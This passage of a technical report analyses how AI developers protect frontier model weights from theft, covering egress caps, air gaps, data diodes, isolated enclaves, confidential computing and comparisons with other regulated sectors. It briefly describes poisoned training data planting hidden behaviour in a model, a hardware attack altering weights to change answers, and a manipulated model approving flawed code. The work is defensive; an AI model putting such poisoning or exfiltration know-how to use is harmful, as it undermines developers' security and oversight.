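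In the million-token service example, each token can carry at most about 16 bits if the system lets only valid tokens out. A thief who could use the whole channel unchecked would then need 5.8 days to take 1 TB. If verification slowed the theft 200 times, it would take a little over three years, or about five and a half months if the file were compressed to 144 GB. Five and a half months is only moderately longer than a typical espionage intrusion, so verification makes a cap workable for a large text service but doesn't make up for poor detection elsewhere.

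### Anthropic's controls

The most unusual measure in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) was its limits on outbound bandwidth, which the company called "preliminary" and "experimental". Anthropic was combining these limits with monitoring, since other security systems can block unusually heavy traffic leaving the computing environments that hold its model weights.

Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief could hardly get the weights out before being detected, even after compromising much else. It also reported that setting the limits made suspicious traffic easier to recognise, because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

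The report gives no figure for the cap, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The ASL-3 protections are not designed to stop state attackers. This limitation matters more for a cap than for most defences because state attackers are the most likely to wait months for a slow transfer.

An Anthropic employee co-authored the verification study, which cites the company as a user of egress limits. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing the theft of its models among its highest-priority goals.

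### Caps that software cannot raise

An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's login, can raise a cap set in software. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore calls for hardware to limit the data leaving a weight enclave.

The simplest hardware cap is an inherently slow connection, such as the serial cable of a text console. Sending 1 TB over that cable would take nearly three years. It could still carry about 2,900 tokens a second, which might be enough for a research group but is far too little for a public chatbot. To raise this cap, someone would have to enter the datacentre and replace equipment, which guards and cameras can detect.

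Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to choose a rate based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They acknowledge that the approach assumes a model much larger than the output it has to send, and they require other controls where that isn't true.

The assumption is easier to meet in the case they mainly have in mind, a company that uses its best model for its own research instead of selling access to it. A few thousand employees and their programs need far less text than hundreds of millions of customers. The draft suggests several ways to reduce the output further:

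- Systems that need a lot of data from the model can run inside the enclave, so that the data never crosses the boundary.
- The enclave can discard the model's reasoning before it sends an answer. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning for every 1,000 tokens of answer, this cuts the output to a tenth.
- Programs inside can send out totals and summaries instead of full results.
- The most capable model can write a plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the enclave can carry it out.

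Developers can also compress the answers before sending them, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested in a 2024 proposal for upload limits. If compression reduced the million-token service's text to a quarter of its size, the developer could lower the cap from 4 megabytes per second to 1. A thief who used the entire allowance would then need 11.6 days to send 1 TB instead of 2.9.

Developers who use a hardware cap still need monitoring. The SL5 draft calls for developers to track their bandwidth use, look for hidden data and regularly test whether their own staff can get information out. If all of these measures fail, the cap still limits how much data gets out.

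### Copies between sites

A developer that serves customers from several datacentres has to copy each new model to all of them. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, one copy of a 1 TB model would take three months. Lifting the cap for each transfer would avoid this delay, but an intruder could then get data out by waiting for the next release or forging a request for one.

Thiergart and colleagues would instead move data too large for the cap on encrypted disks. A courier can carry a terabyte across a continent in a day, and a stolen disk is useless without its key, which should travel separately. This method suits RAND's rule that several people approve each full copy, because someone has to hand over a physical object. However, it creates a new risk from insiders who can obtain both a disk and its key.

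The burden is limited because the cap applies only to outbound data. A serving site receives weights but has no reason to send them on, so only the site that releases new models has to prepare disks. Releasing a model every month to ten sites would require 120 deliveries a year, which is inconvenient but manageable for a company that spends billions on datacentres.

### Training spread over several datacentres

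Outbound caps are harder to apply when several sites train one model together. Usually, each site calculates a gradient for every weight using different data, and the sites then combine their gradients to keep their copies of the model identical. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per gradient, each site contributes about 2 TB to every exchange, and in ordinary training the sites make an exchange every few seconds or minutes.

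No useful cap could allow that. Even one exchange a day would need an average of 185 megabits per second, and a thief using that link could send out 1 TB of weights in 12 hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, they speculate that each site could instead train separately during the day, with couriers exchanging the gradients on disks. It is not known whether a frontier model would learn as well with so few exchanges.

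The other option is to put a fast encrypted link between two sites and treat them as a single enclave. An intruder at one site could then send the weights quickly only to the other site, which would have the same strict cap on data leaving the enclave. This would allow ordinary training, but the security of the weights would depend on the encryption equipment at each end, and a state that could break or tamper with that equipment could extract the weights quickly. The SL5 draft does not allow such links between weight enclaves, and calls for evidence on whether any long-distance connection can withstand a state attacker. Until this is known, a developer that wants a strict cap on its most sensitive model should train it at one site.

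## Air gaps, one-way links and isolated weight enclaves

An egress cap slows the theft of weights over a connection that the developer keeps open. Isolation removes the connection, or uses hardware to restrict it to one direction. Without a connection, even an intruder with every password in the company can't send weights out over the network. But people and disks have to go in and out, and a model is only useful if someone can query it, so every isolated system keeps some openings.

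### Four ways to separate two networks

Segmentation leaves two networks physically connected and relies on firewall or switch rules to limit traffic between them. An air gap leaves no connection, and a data diode leaves one that carries data in only one direction. A guard is a computer between two networks that takes each message apart, checks its contents and passes on only what its rules permit.

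| Separation | What can still cross | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Any traffic the rules permit | An intruder exploits the firewall or changes its rules |
| Air gap | Disks, new equipment, people and faint radio signals | Somebody brings in an infected disk or connects a cable |
| Data diode | Any data, in one direction | Malicious data enters the permitted way, or another link offers a way back |
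| Guard | Messages that pass inspection | An attacker hides data in a normal-looking message, or exploits the guard's own code |

A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a light sensor at the other. No software can make the sensor emit light, so even an intruder who controls the computers on both sides cannot reverse the flow of data. The receiver cannot confirm that a file arrived, so the sender transmits the data several times or adds extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

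The right direction for a diode depends on what the owner wants to protect. An inward diode can bring training data to a model without giving its weights a way out. An outward diode can let a power station publish its sensor readings without accepting commands. Two diodes in opposite directions amount to a two-way connection, since an intruder can send instructions in through one and receive weights through the other. The security of such a pair depends on what happens to the data between them.

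Guards do that kind of checking, but according to NIST's catalogue of controls, as quoted by Thiergart and colleagues, the capabilities of high-assurance guards are generally not available in ordinary commercial products. Even a high-assurance guard would have difficulty detecting weights hidden in the wording of a plausible answer.

The radio signals in the table are a greater threat to encryption keys than to weights. In 2014, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel made an isolated computer's display cable transmit data to a nearby mobile phone at up to 60 bytes a second. At that speed, a terabyte would take more than 500 years to transmit, but a 32-byte key would take about half a second. Shielding therefore matters most where an attacker might already have an encrypted copy of the weights and need only the key.

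### Malware that crossed air gaps

In 2008, a self-copying program, or worm, called Agent.btz reached the US military's classified networks, which have no direct connection to the internet. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, disclosed in 2010 that it had started with a flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. A foreign intelligence agency had put the worm on the drive. The worm copied itself onto other removable drives, which staff carried between machines. The clean-up took about 14 months, and the military banned removable drives for more than a year.

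The drives could also carry data back out. According to the security company Kaspersky, Agent.btz saved information about infected computers to a file on the drive, where another program could collect it once the drive was plugged into an internet-connected machine. Lynn did not say that any secrets had left this way.

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. It spread partly on USB drives, using a Windows flaw that let its code run as soon as somebody viewed the drive's contents. That flaw was one of four zero-days it used. Early copies infected five Iranian organisations that seem to have supplied the nuclear programme, so a contractor's drive or laptop may have carried it into the plant.

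Stuxnet could do its damage without an outside connection because its instructions were built in. In that respect it was more dangerous to an isolated system than the SolarWinds backdoor, which had to contact a server. Some of Stuxnet's components also carried valid signatures, made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. A developer that isolates its weights should therefore accept only code it has signed itself, and keep that signing key off any connected machine.

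These cases are strong evidence that an air gap won't keep out a state's malware if staff move drives across it. They are weaker evidence about theft of weights, because neither program is known to have carried out anything close to a terabyte. Still, disks are well suited to moving that much data. One 4 TB disk leaving a building each week can carry as much as a connection running continuously at 53 megabits per second, which is 53 times what a cap of 1 megabit per second would allow.

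Disks that leave are therefore a bigger risk to weights than disks that enter. The owner can bring data in on disks that never leave, and destroy them inside when they wear out. It can also disable USB ports on every machine except one used for inspection. Two people should approve any disk that has to leave. Unless the disk is meant to carry a model to another site, the owner should prepare it on a machine with no access to the weights.

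### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach RAND's highest security level within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard of March 2026, by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It concentrates on the parts of security that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

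The draft describes two levels of isolation. The outer level is the SL5 network, where the company develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models. This network has no connection to outside networks. The inner level consists of weight enclaves within the SL5 network, which hold those models. Researchers work mostly on the SL5 network outside the enclaves and send questions to a model in an enclave through a link with a hardware cap. An enclave can run only code that the company has tested and signed.

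Code and questions enter the enclaves over a network and answers come out, so the enclaves are better described as having one narrow, guarded opening than as "air-gapped subnetworks", the draft's term. An intruder on the SL5 network can still try to exploit the software that reads the questions, so the cap and the signature checks have to keep working even if that software fails.

Each enclave must be in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly, and anything too large for the cap travels on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether an enclave needs its own building, a separate room or just a locked rack. The answer will greatly affect the cost, because a developer can fence off a rack in an existing hall but may need years to put up a building.

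Thiergart said in 2025 that it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert, where many datacentres are. The draft therefore allows the outer network to span several cities, with encrypted links connecting secured offices, for example in San Francisco, to distant datacentres.

Each of these links needs at least two encryptors (devices that encrypt everything passing through them), connected in series and made by different companies. If an attacker defeats the outer one, the data is still encrypted. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance of knowing a secret flaw in any one maker's device. Two devices from the same maker would probably share the flaw, so the chance of getting through both would stay near 10 per cent. With two makers and unrelated flaws, it would fall to 1 per cent.

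Such a network is isolated only as long as the encryption works. The fibre between two cities may belong to a telephone company, and outsiders may be able to record the traffic or cut the cable. The draft leaves open whether any such link can withstand an attack by a state. It also leaves open how to provide backup for the encryptors, which should block all traffic when they fail.

### Bringing in data and updates

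A developer cannot completely seal a training network, because training needs large amounts of outside data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 TB of text. A one-way link into the network, running at 10 gigabits per second, could deliver that in about 13 hours without bringing in disks that someone could carry back out.

The content of the data is a harder problem. An attacker may plant text on the internet that teaches a model a hidden behaviour, or hide instructions in a file that a model will later read. Thiergart and colleagues treat such material as malicious code. All outside data would first go to a staging area physically separate from internal systems, where programs would screen it. Flagged data would stay there until a person had reviewed all of it, or a sample large enough to show whether the screening works.

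Reviewing every flagged document would be slow. If a collection has 10 billion documents and the screening flags one in 10,000, reviewers have a million to read. At two minutes each, that is about 33,000 hours, or more than 17 years' work for one person. The draft also asks companies to record which version of the screening program checked each item, so that they can check it again with a better one.

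Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers, and they don't know whether a good enough method will be developed. A poisoned document does not by itself give a thief a way to get weights out. It is more dangerous where AI models write or review the code that goes into an enclave, because a manipulated model could approve code containing a flaw that an intruder needs.

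Software updates cross the same boundary. If staff bring them in once a week, an urgent fix may wait up to seven days before testing begins. That delay is acceptable for a flaw that only an outsider could exploit, because outsiders can't connect. It is less acceptable for a flaw in an enclave's opening, so the company needs a faster procedure for those fixes that still requires two people and a signature.

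### Accelerators that shut out their own host

Even inside an enclave, the weights are unencrypted while the chips use them. On an ordinary server, the host can read much of what the accelerators hold, so an intruder who takes over the host can copy the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, and it also matters to developers that rent machines. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a model owner, a customer and a service provider who each want the computation to run without having to trust the others.

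In Thiergart and colleagues' design, the accelerator decides what its host may see. A calculation would go through these steps:

1. The weights or the question arrive encrypted, and the host passes them on without being able to read them.
2. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to the part of memory it is about to use.
3. It decrypts the data, does the calculation and encrypts the result.
4. Only then does it give the host access to that memory again.

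The data must not be decrypted before the second step, because the host could copy it in between. The accelerators also have to identify one another cryptographically and encrypt what they exchange over the fabric, so that a device attached to the cables cannot read the data. Each chip accepts only firmware that its maker has signed, even if the host's administrator tries to install something else.

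Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes an experiment in which Eclypsium engineers changed a model's weights in a running machine that lacked strong memory protection. The change took under a minute and altered the model's answers. An attacker needs access to a baseboard management controller (BMC) or to a data processing unit, a chip that handles a server's network traffic, and certain protections have to be off. An attacker with this access can also read memory. NVIDIA, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that strong memory protections block the attack.

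Current chips have some of the features proposed in the draft. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell accelerator has a private signing key, fused into the chip at the factory, that software can never read. A remote service checks a signed report from the accelerator and measurements from a protected zone in the server's main processor before anyone sends a decryption key. NVIDIA measured speeds up to 98 per cent of those without protection, but this is a vendor's best case, and tasks made up of many small steps slow down more.

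This falls short of the draft in several ways. Memory isolation on Blackwell, like code verification, depends on the main processor, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to enforce it alone. An attacker who defeats the processor's protection may therefore defeat the accelerator's too. NVIDIA's check typically runs once, at start-up, while the draft calls for continuous checks. The servers NVIDIA describes protect groups of up to eight accelerators. Eight could hold a 1 TB model for serving but are far too few for a large training job.

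NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application flaws and the security of outside networks and storage among the things its approach does not cover. If a flaw in the program that serves the model makes it return weights, the hardware will still protect that program while it does so. Confidential computing also does not prevent an attacker from combining approved operations to leak data.

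*CloakLM*, a 2026 research paper, argues that confidential computing protects data moving between chips but does little to stop an attacker from rebuilding a model from weights already in an accelerator's memory. Popular software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which helps anyone who gains access to the memory. The paper proposes splitting the blocks and shuffling the pieces. This would make a stolen copy of the memory harder to use, but it isn't encryption, and an attacker who also obtained the map of where each piece went could reassemble the model.

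Physical attacks are the largest gap. Chipmakers exclude them from the attacks they say their chips resist, according to Thiergart and colleagues, who want chips that detect tampering and perhaps erase their secrets. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key could use it to forge reports. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme that releases decryption keys only to approved hardware, and notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the signing key is still in its chip or has been extracted.

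Better hardware may not be ready by the Task Force's target date. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against top-tier states needs 18 months to four years of development. Counting from the agenda's publication in July 2026, development would finish between January 2028 and July 2030, and the later date misses the target. The agenda also suggests a chip that can only serve a finished model. It would have few instructions and keep the weights in a separate memory, with fixed pathways that could not carry them to the output area. Such a chip would be easier to check than a general-purpose accelerator, but it could not be used for training.

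### RAND's secure inference datacentre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built sites that would only answer questions with a model already trained elsewhere and should reach SL5. The proposal divides the system into strictly separate partitions, connects them with data diodes, and uses mathematically proven protocols for the exchanges between them. Designers would include as few features as possible and work in one continuous process from the general concept down to the circuits.

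The following route for a question is an illustration of how those parts could fit together, not RAND's specification:

1. A user's question arrives in an outer partition, which converts it to a simple fixed format and discards everything else.
2. An inward diode carries it to a checking partition, which rejects anything that does not match the format.
3. The question goes to the partition with the weights, where the model writes an answer.
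4. An output partition checks the answer's format and length and limits how many answers may leave in an hour.
5. An outward diode carries the answer to the user.

The pair of diodes forms a two-way route, so keeping the weights in depends mainly on the inner partitions. If the site may release 10,000 answers a day of at most 5 kilobytes each, an intruder who replaced every answer with stolen data would need almost 55 years to send 1 TB, or five and a half if the file were compressed to a tenth of its size. The diodes still help, because an intruder outside can't exchange messages in both directions with the output partition, and one who takes over the output partition can't use that link to attack inwards.

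Formal proof gives more assurance than testing for the parts where a mistake would be fatal, because it can show that a program behaves as specified for every possible input, not just the ones tested. For instance, it could establish that the output partition never releases a message longer than 5 kilobytes, but not that the message is an honest answer, unless somebody could define honesty precisely enough to prove it. A proof of the program also doesn't cover a faulty chip or a signal that leaks through the power supply.

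Proofs are practical only for small programs, which is one reason to leave features out. The best-known program with such a proof is seL4, the core of an operating system. It had about 8,700 lines of code when its developers finished the first proof in 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work. The software that runs a large model is far bigger, so a developer would have to limit the proofs to the gates around it and assume that the model's own partition might be compromised.

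Four months before the proposal, Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a consultant, set out a similar approach in their slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They started from the losses that must never happen and worked out what each part of the system must do to prevent them. They chose a site that can tolerate delays and interruptions, with fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, restricted physical inputs and very few staff. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose datacentre has "limited upside". This judgement is based on a design exercise, but it matches the experience of Cisco's customers, who kept facing new flaws in their general-purpose gateways.

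Fixed software greatly reduces the number of things that can cross the boundary, because there are no weekly updates for an attacker to infect and no researchers who need to try new code. However, a flaw discovered later may stay in place until the operator rebuilds part of the site, and a better model may need a new installation. An operator who relies on fixed software should therefore assume that an attacker will eventually know all its flaws, and make sure that knowing them isn't enough for an attack to succeed.

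RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says that proven technologies are enough to build them today. In 2024 it wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. Both statements can be true if a site that never trains a model and has few users is much easier to secure than a whole AI company. But RAND's recommended next step is detailed design and prototyping, so its claim about proven technologies applies to the components. It will remain uncertain whether a complete site can keep out a state's best attackers until a skilled team has tried to break into one.

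### Serving the public and training across sites

Many developers would object that none of this fits their business. They earn money by serving hundreds of millions of people over the internet, and may want to train one model in several datacentres. An isolated system appears to rule out both. In 2025 Thiergart herself listed as an unsolved problem whether a company at SL5 could still serve a model.

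The Task Force responds by focusing on AI research inside the company, which Thiergart and colleagues expect to become worth more than selling access to the model. RAND instead accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its sites unsuitable for general use. Those limits are workable for a government department with a few thousand analysts but not for a consumer chatbot.

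Neither reply shows how to isolate a model that the public uses. A developer could keep its newest model in an enclave and serve an older or weaker one from ordinary datacentres. If it used each new model internally for six months before release, isolation would protect the weights while they are worth most to a rival. After release, a thief could try to steal the copies in the ordinary datacentres. If competition forces the developer to release every model within days of finishing it, the enclave protects very little.

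The Task Force has no firm answer yet on training across sites, and the question does not arise for RAND's sites because they do no training. That leaves the training site as the weak point, since a thief who copies the weights there does not need to attack the isolated serving site. An isolated serving site is worth its cost only if the developer protects the training site, and the disks used to transfer the weights, about as well.

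### The encryption warning of December 2026

Isolated sites depend on encryption whenever weights or questions travel between them. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government of recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

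The same day, the NSA urged owners of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA tells them to find and remove several methods that the government has not approved, but it does not say that anyone has broken them. It suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change.

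A few days earlier, Anthropic had published research on how a powerful model might attack lattice cryptography, which some of the new standards use. Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered long-term confidence in one type of lattice. According to Matishak and Martin, it wasn't clear whether the agencies were referring to this research, and the NSA's guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. A developer therefore can't tell from the warning whether its own links are safe.

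It can still reduce how much depends on any one method. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in order to decrypt it later. Someone who records the transfer of a 1 TB model has the whole file and needs only a way to decrypt it. The recording may be as useful as a stolen copy if decryption takes six months, but the model will probably be worthless if it takes ten years. Weights are therefore less exposed to this tactic than diplomatic secrets.

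This makes the SL5 draft's rule that weights travel between enclaves on encrypted disks look wiser. A spy can record traffic on a long fibre without anyone noticing, but has to get hold of a disk to copy it, which the courier may notice. The links between sites would still carry code, questions and answers, which are also valuable, but not the full weights.

If the two encryptors on each link use the same mathematical method, a weakness discovered in that method would defeat both at once. The draft requires encryptors from different makers because they rarely make the same programming mistake, but this does not protect against a flaw in a shared method. A developer can ask for two devices that use different approved methods. The standard the draft sets for the encryptors, FIPS 140-3 Level 3, may also be inadequate. *AI Security Priorities* points out that the standard was not explicitly designed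 with state attackers in mind, and the draft leaves open whether companies need the stronger encryptors that the NSA certifies for government use.

Signatures may be the harder problem, because the enclaves use them to decide which code may run and which chips may receive a decryption key. An attacker who could forge them would not need to wait until old recordings could be decrypted. A software update can introduce a new signature method, but a key or checking circuit built into a chip may be impossible to change. The NSA warned government buyers that buying products without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly hardware replacement. An AI developer ordering accelerators for use until 2030 has the same reason to ask which signature methods they support before it signs the contract.

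## Comparison with classified files, card data, signing keys and nuclear plants

Governments, banks and power companies were protecting valuable data and machines from network attacks long before frontier models existed. Most of their security rules are compulsory, and an outside party checks compliance. Investigators have also documented failures of these defences in more detail than anyone has published about an AI developer's defences.

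### Classified files

US classified networks have to keep out the same foreign intelligence services that would want a frontier model. Under Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), staff may store, read or discuss the most sensitive intelligence only in an accredited facility, which has to meet standards for walls, locks, alarms and stray radio signals. Under CNSSI 1253, which covers the computers, a system's owner rates the harm from a loss of secrecy, accuracy or availability as low, moderate or high, and uses the ratings to select controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Impact Level 6, a Defense Department category, covers cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret. These services run on separate equipment, connect to the department's Secret network instead of the internet, and are run by staff with clearances.

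NIST's baseline requires systems rated moderate or high to block unapproved network traffic and programs. It lets each organisation set its own deadline for patches. An official must accept a system's remaining risks before anyone uses it. To read a classified file, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know what is in the file.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor and former system administrator for the NSA, took more than 1.5 million documents, according to the House intelligence committee. He had a clearance and a login, and he carried files out on portable storage, so rules against outside connections didn't stop him. If the documents averaged a megabyte each, which is only a guess, they came to 1.5 TB, about the size of a frontier model. The NSA then announced a two-person rule for its administrators.

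Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified information on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. He first typed out what he had read, then later photographed printed pages. An Air Force investigation found that colleagues had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need but had not fully reported it. It also found that nobody monitored what people printed. His method would not work on model weights, since a terabyte equals about 200 million pages of text.

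Both men were insiders with Top Secret clearances, which more than a million Americans hold. A developer can give far fewer people access to its model weights. RAND's SL3 limit of 20 people who can copy the weights would not work for most intelligence reports, which are useless unless analysts read them.

Some frontier weights are already on classified networks. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that versions of Claude for national security work run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user has at least a Secret clearance. The most capable model behind those versions was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also served to the public through ordinary cloud services. The government versions have extra training, so their weights differ, but a thief who wanted the model's general abilities would presumably target the commercial copy.

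The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies ICD 705's construction rules to AI buildings but removes the outside check by having the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit the building. It also replaces government clearances with a private vetting scheme that has five sensitivity levels. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough without government help. An employer can interview a candidate's references but can't search intelligence files for the candidate's foreign contacts.

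### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) comes from the card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, and binds shops and payment companies through their contracts. Version 4.0.1 has been the only active version since the start of 2025.

Firewalls must block any traffic into or out of systems that handle card data unless the business needs it. Systems that store the data must not be directly reachable from the internet. Operators must install patches for critical flaws within a month, and everyone who logs in to systems that handle card data needs multifactor authentication. The standard does not require a general allowlist of programs, but an online shop must authorise and list every script on its payment page. Technical controls must prevent staff who connect remotely from copying card numbers unless they have explicit permission. This resembles RAND's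 advice to let researchers use weights without copying them.

Independent assessors examine the largest merchants every year, while small shops mostly fill in a questionnaire. Target, an American retail chain, was certified in September 2013. Two months later, intruders entered with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, reached the tills and took data from about 40 million cards. The tills had to hold each card number unencrypted in memory for a moment during the sale, and the intruders' program copied it then. An accelerator running a model to answer users' questions has the same weakness, except that the weights stay unencrypted for as long as the model is running.

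US Senate commerce committee staff later reported that Target had missed several automatic warnings. They suggested an allowlist of upload destinations could have stopped the data from leaving. The card standard already prohibited unauthorised outbound traffic from systems with card data, so the assessors had either missed the problem or visited before it arose. A yearly certificate is therefore limited evidence of what a firewall will allow in a given week.

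### Certificate authorities' signing keys

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank. A certificate authority provides that evidence by signing a certificate with a private key. Anyone else who can use that key can impersonate websites.

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for protecting certificate authorities' signing keys. An authority must keep its signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs what it receives and does not release the key in readable form. Backing up or restoring a key takes at least two trusted employees in a secured room. Root keys, which vouch for all the authority's other keys, belong on offline or air-gapped machines. On its certificate systems, the authority may enable only the applications, accounts and network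 ports it has approved. The forum's network rules have long given authorities 96 hours after discovering a critical flaw to fix it, plan a fix or record why none is needed.

Auditors check certificate authorities every year, but browser makers have more power over them. If browser makers stop trusting an authority, its certificates cause warnings on almost every computer in the world, and customers no longer have a reason to buy them.

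DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, lost browser makers' trust in 2011. An intruder got in through its public web servers, which ran outdated software, and reached the servers that issued certificates. According to Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, these servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator login worked on all of them. The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates. Someone used a false Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July but did not tell the public. The fraud came to light only at the end of August, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

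DigiNotar had passed its audits, and its keys were in hardware modules. The intruder didn't need to copy the keys, because the modules signed whatever the compromised servers sent. Similarly, an interface that prevents anyone from copying model weights still lets an intruder use the model for as long as the break-in lasts.

### Nuclear plant controls

The danger with a nuclear plant's digital controls is a false command or reading, since they contain few secrets worth stealing. The rules therefore aim mainly at safe operation. The federal regulation 10 CFR 73.54 requires plant operators to give "high assurance" that cyberattacks cannot disable systems for safety, security or emergency response.

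Regulatory Guide 5.71, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes one acceptable way to comply. It divides the plant's networks into levels, puts the safety and control systems in the most protected level, and allows data to flow only outwards from the top two. Many plants use data diodes to enforce this one-way flow.

The regulation does not set a fixed deadline for patches. Under the guide, operators test each patch before installing it on a control system. They also remove programs and services that the equipment does not need, and control portable disks and laptops. Anyone who could affect safety electronically, even from off site, has to pass a background check. The NRC inspects the plants on site and can fine an operator or order a shutdown.

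In January 2003 the Slammer worm entered the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the company's firewall. It spread to a plant server that lacked a patch Microsoft had released six months earlier. A display of safety readings was down for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and nobody was hurt. The current regulation dates from 2009, so the incident does not show how well that regulation works.

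A later attack, on the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas in 2017, is better evidence. US prosecutors say Russian intelligence officers broke into the plant's business network, but did not allege that they reached the reactor's controls. Keeping the controls separate from the business network should have this result, though it isn't clear how hard the intruders tried to get further.

The nuclear rules also assign responsibility for defending against the strongest attackers. An operator has to defend against a "design basis threat", an attacker whose abilities the NRC defines. Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, exempts operators from designing their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, which leaves that defence to the government. By contrast, each AI developer decides which attackers it will try to stop, and no agency is responsible for stopping the rest.

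### How model weights differ

| | Classified files | Card data | Authority's signing key | Nuclear controls | Frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | From one page to many terabytes | About 100 bytes per card | A few hundred bytes | Unimportant, as one command can do harm | About 1 TB or more |
| Who and what must use it | Up to thousands of readers per file | Millions of shops and tills | A few staff and modules | Operators and controllers at one plant | A few dozen to hundreds of staff, thousands of chips |
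| Usable without being revealed? | No | Partly, with substitute numbers | Yes | Does not apply | Yes to customers, but the chips need it unencrypted |
| Can theft be undone? | No | Yes, by cancelling the card | Largely, by withdrawing trust and replacing the key | Does not apply, and physical damage may be permanent | No, though the value fades |
| Internet connection | None directly | Indirect | None for root keys | Outward only, if any | Yes, for models that serve the public |
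| Force of the rules | Law, with prison for offenders | Contract, with fines or exclusion | Exclusion from browsers | Federal licence | General laws and the developer's own framework |

Card issuers can tolerate some theft because they can cancel stolen cards. After the Target breach, trade groups for US banks and credit unions put the cost of replacing almost 22 million cards at just over $200 million, or about $9 each. A certificate authority's customers suffer more disruption when browsers stop trusting a stolen key, but the key is soon useless to the thief.

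A developer cannot cancel stolen weights, because the thief's copy runs on the thief's own machines and never has to contact the developer. In an April 2026 incident at Anthropic, by contrast, contractors at data-labelling firms could use the models but not copy their weights. They exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which for about two weeks included access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ended this access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Ending access would not have helped if the contractors had copied the weights. A developer should therefore spend proportionally more on prevention than a bank does, and accept more inconvenience.

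The card industry has also made stolen data less useful. A chip card produces a different code for each payment, so a thief can't reuse a recorded payment at another till. Releasing decryption keys only to approved hardware similarly makes stolen encrypted weights less useful, but it doesn't help after a thief has extracted the decrypted weights.

A hardware security module protects a key well because signing is a calculation small enough to run inside it. Producing one token with a trillion-parameter model that uses all its weights takes roughly two trillion arithmetic operations and a terabyte of fast memory. No such module has anywhere near that capacity, so the developer has to use many accelerators. Even with confidential computing, accelerators lack the physical protection that a certified module must have.

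The main defensive advantage of weights is their size. Under an outbound cap of 1 megabit per second, 1 TB of weights would take 93 days to transfer, while all the card data stolen from Target would take about nine hours and a 512-byte key about four milliseconds. This is one reason certificate authorities keep root keys offline.

### Laws that apply to AI datacentres

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign and follow it can use it as a recognised way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce the cybersecurity requirement from August 2026, with fines of up to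 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, each developer names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets each developer choose its own security goal. The chapter also covers encryption of stored weights, a register of the devices that hold them and multifactor login. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework that companies can copy, with sections on security measures and their effectiveness.

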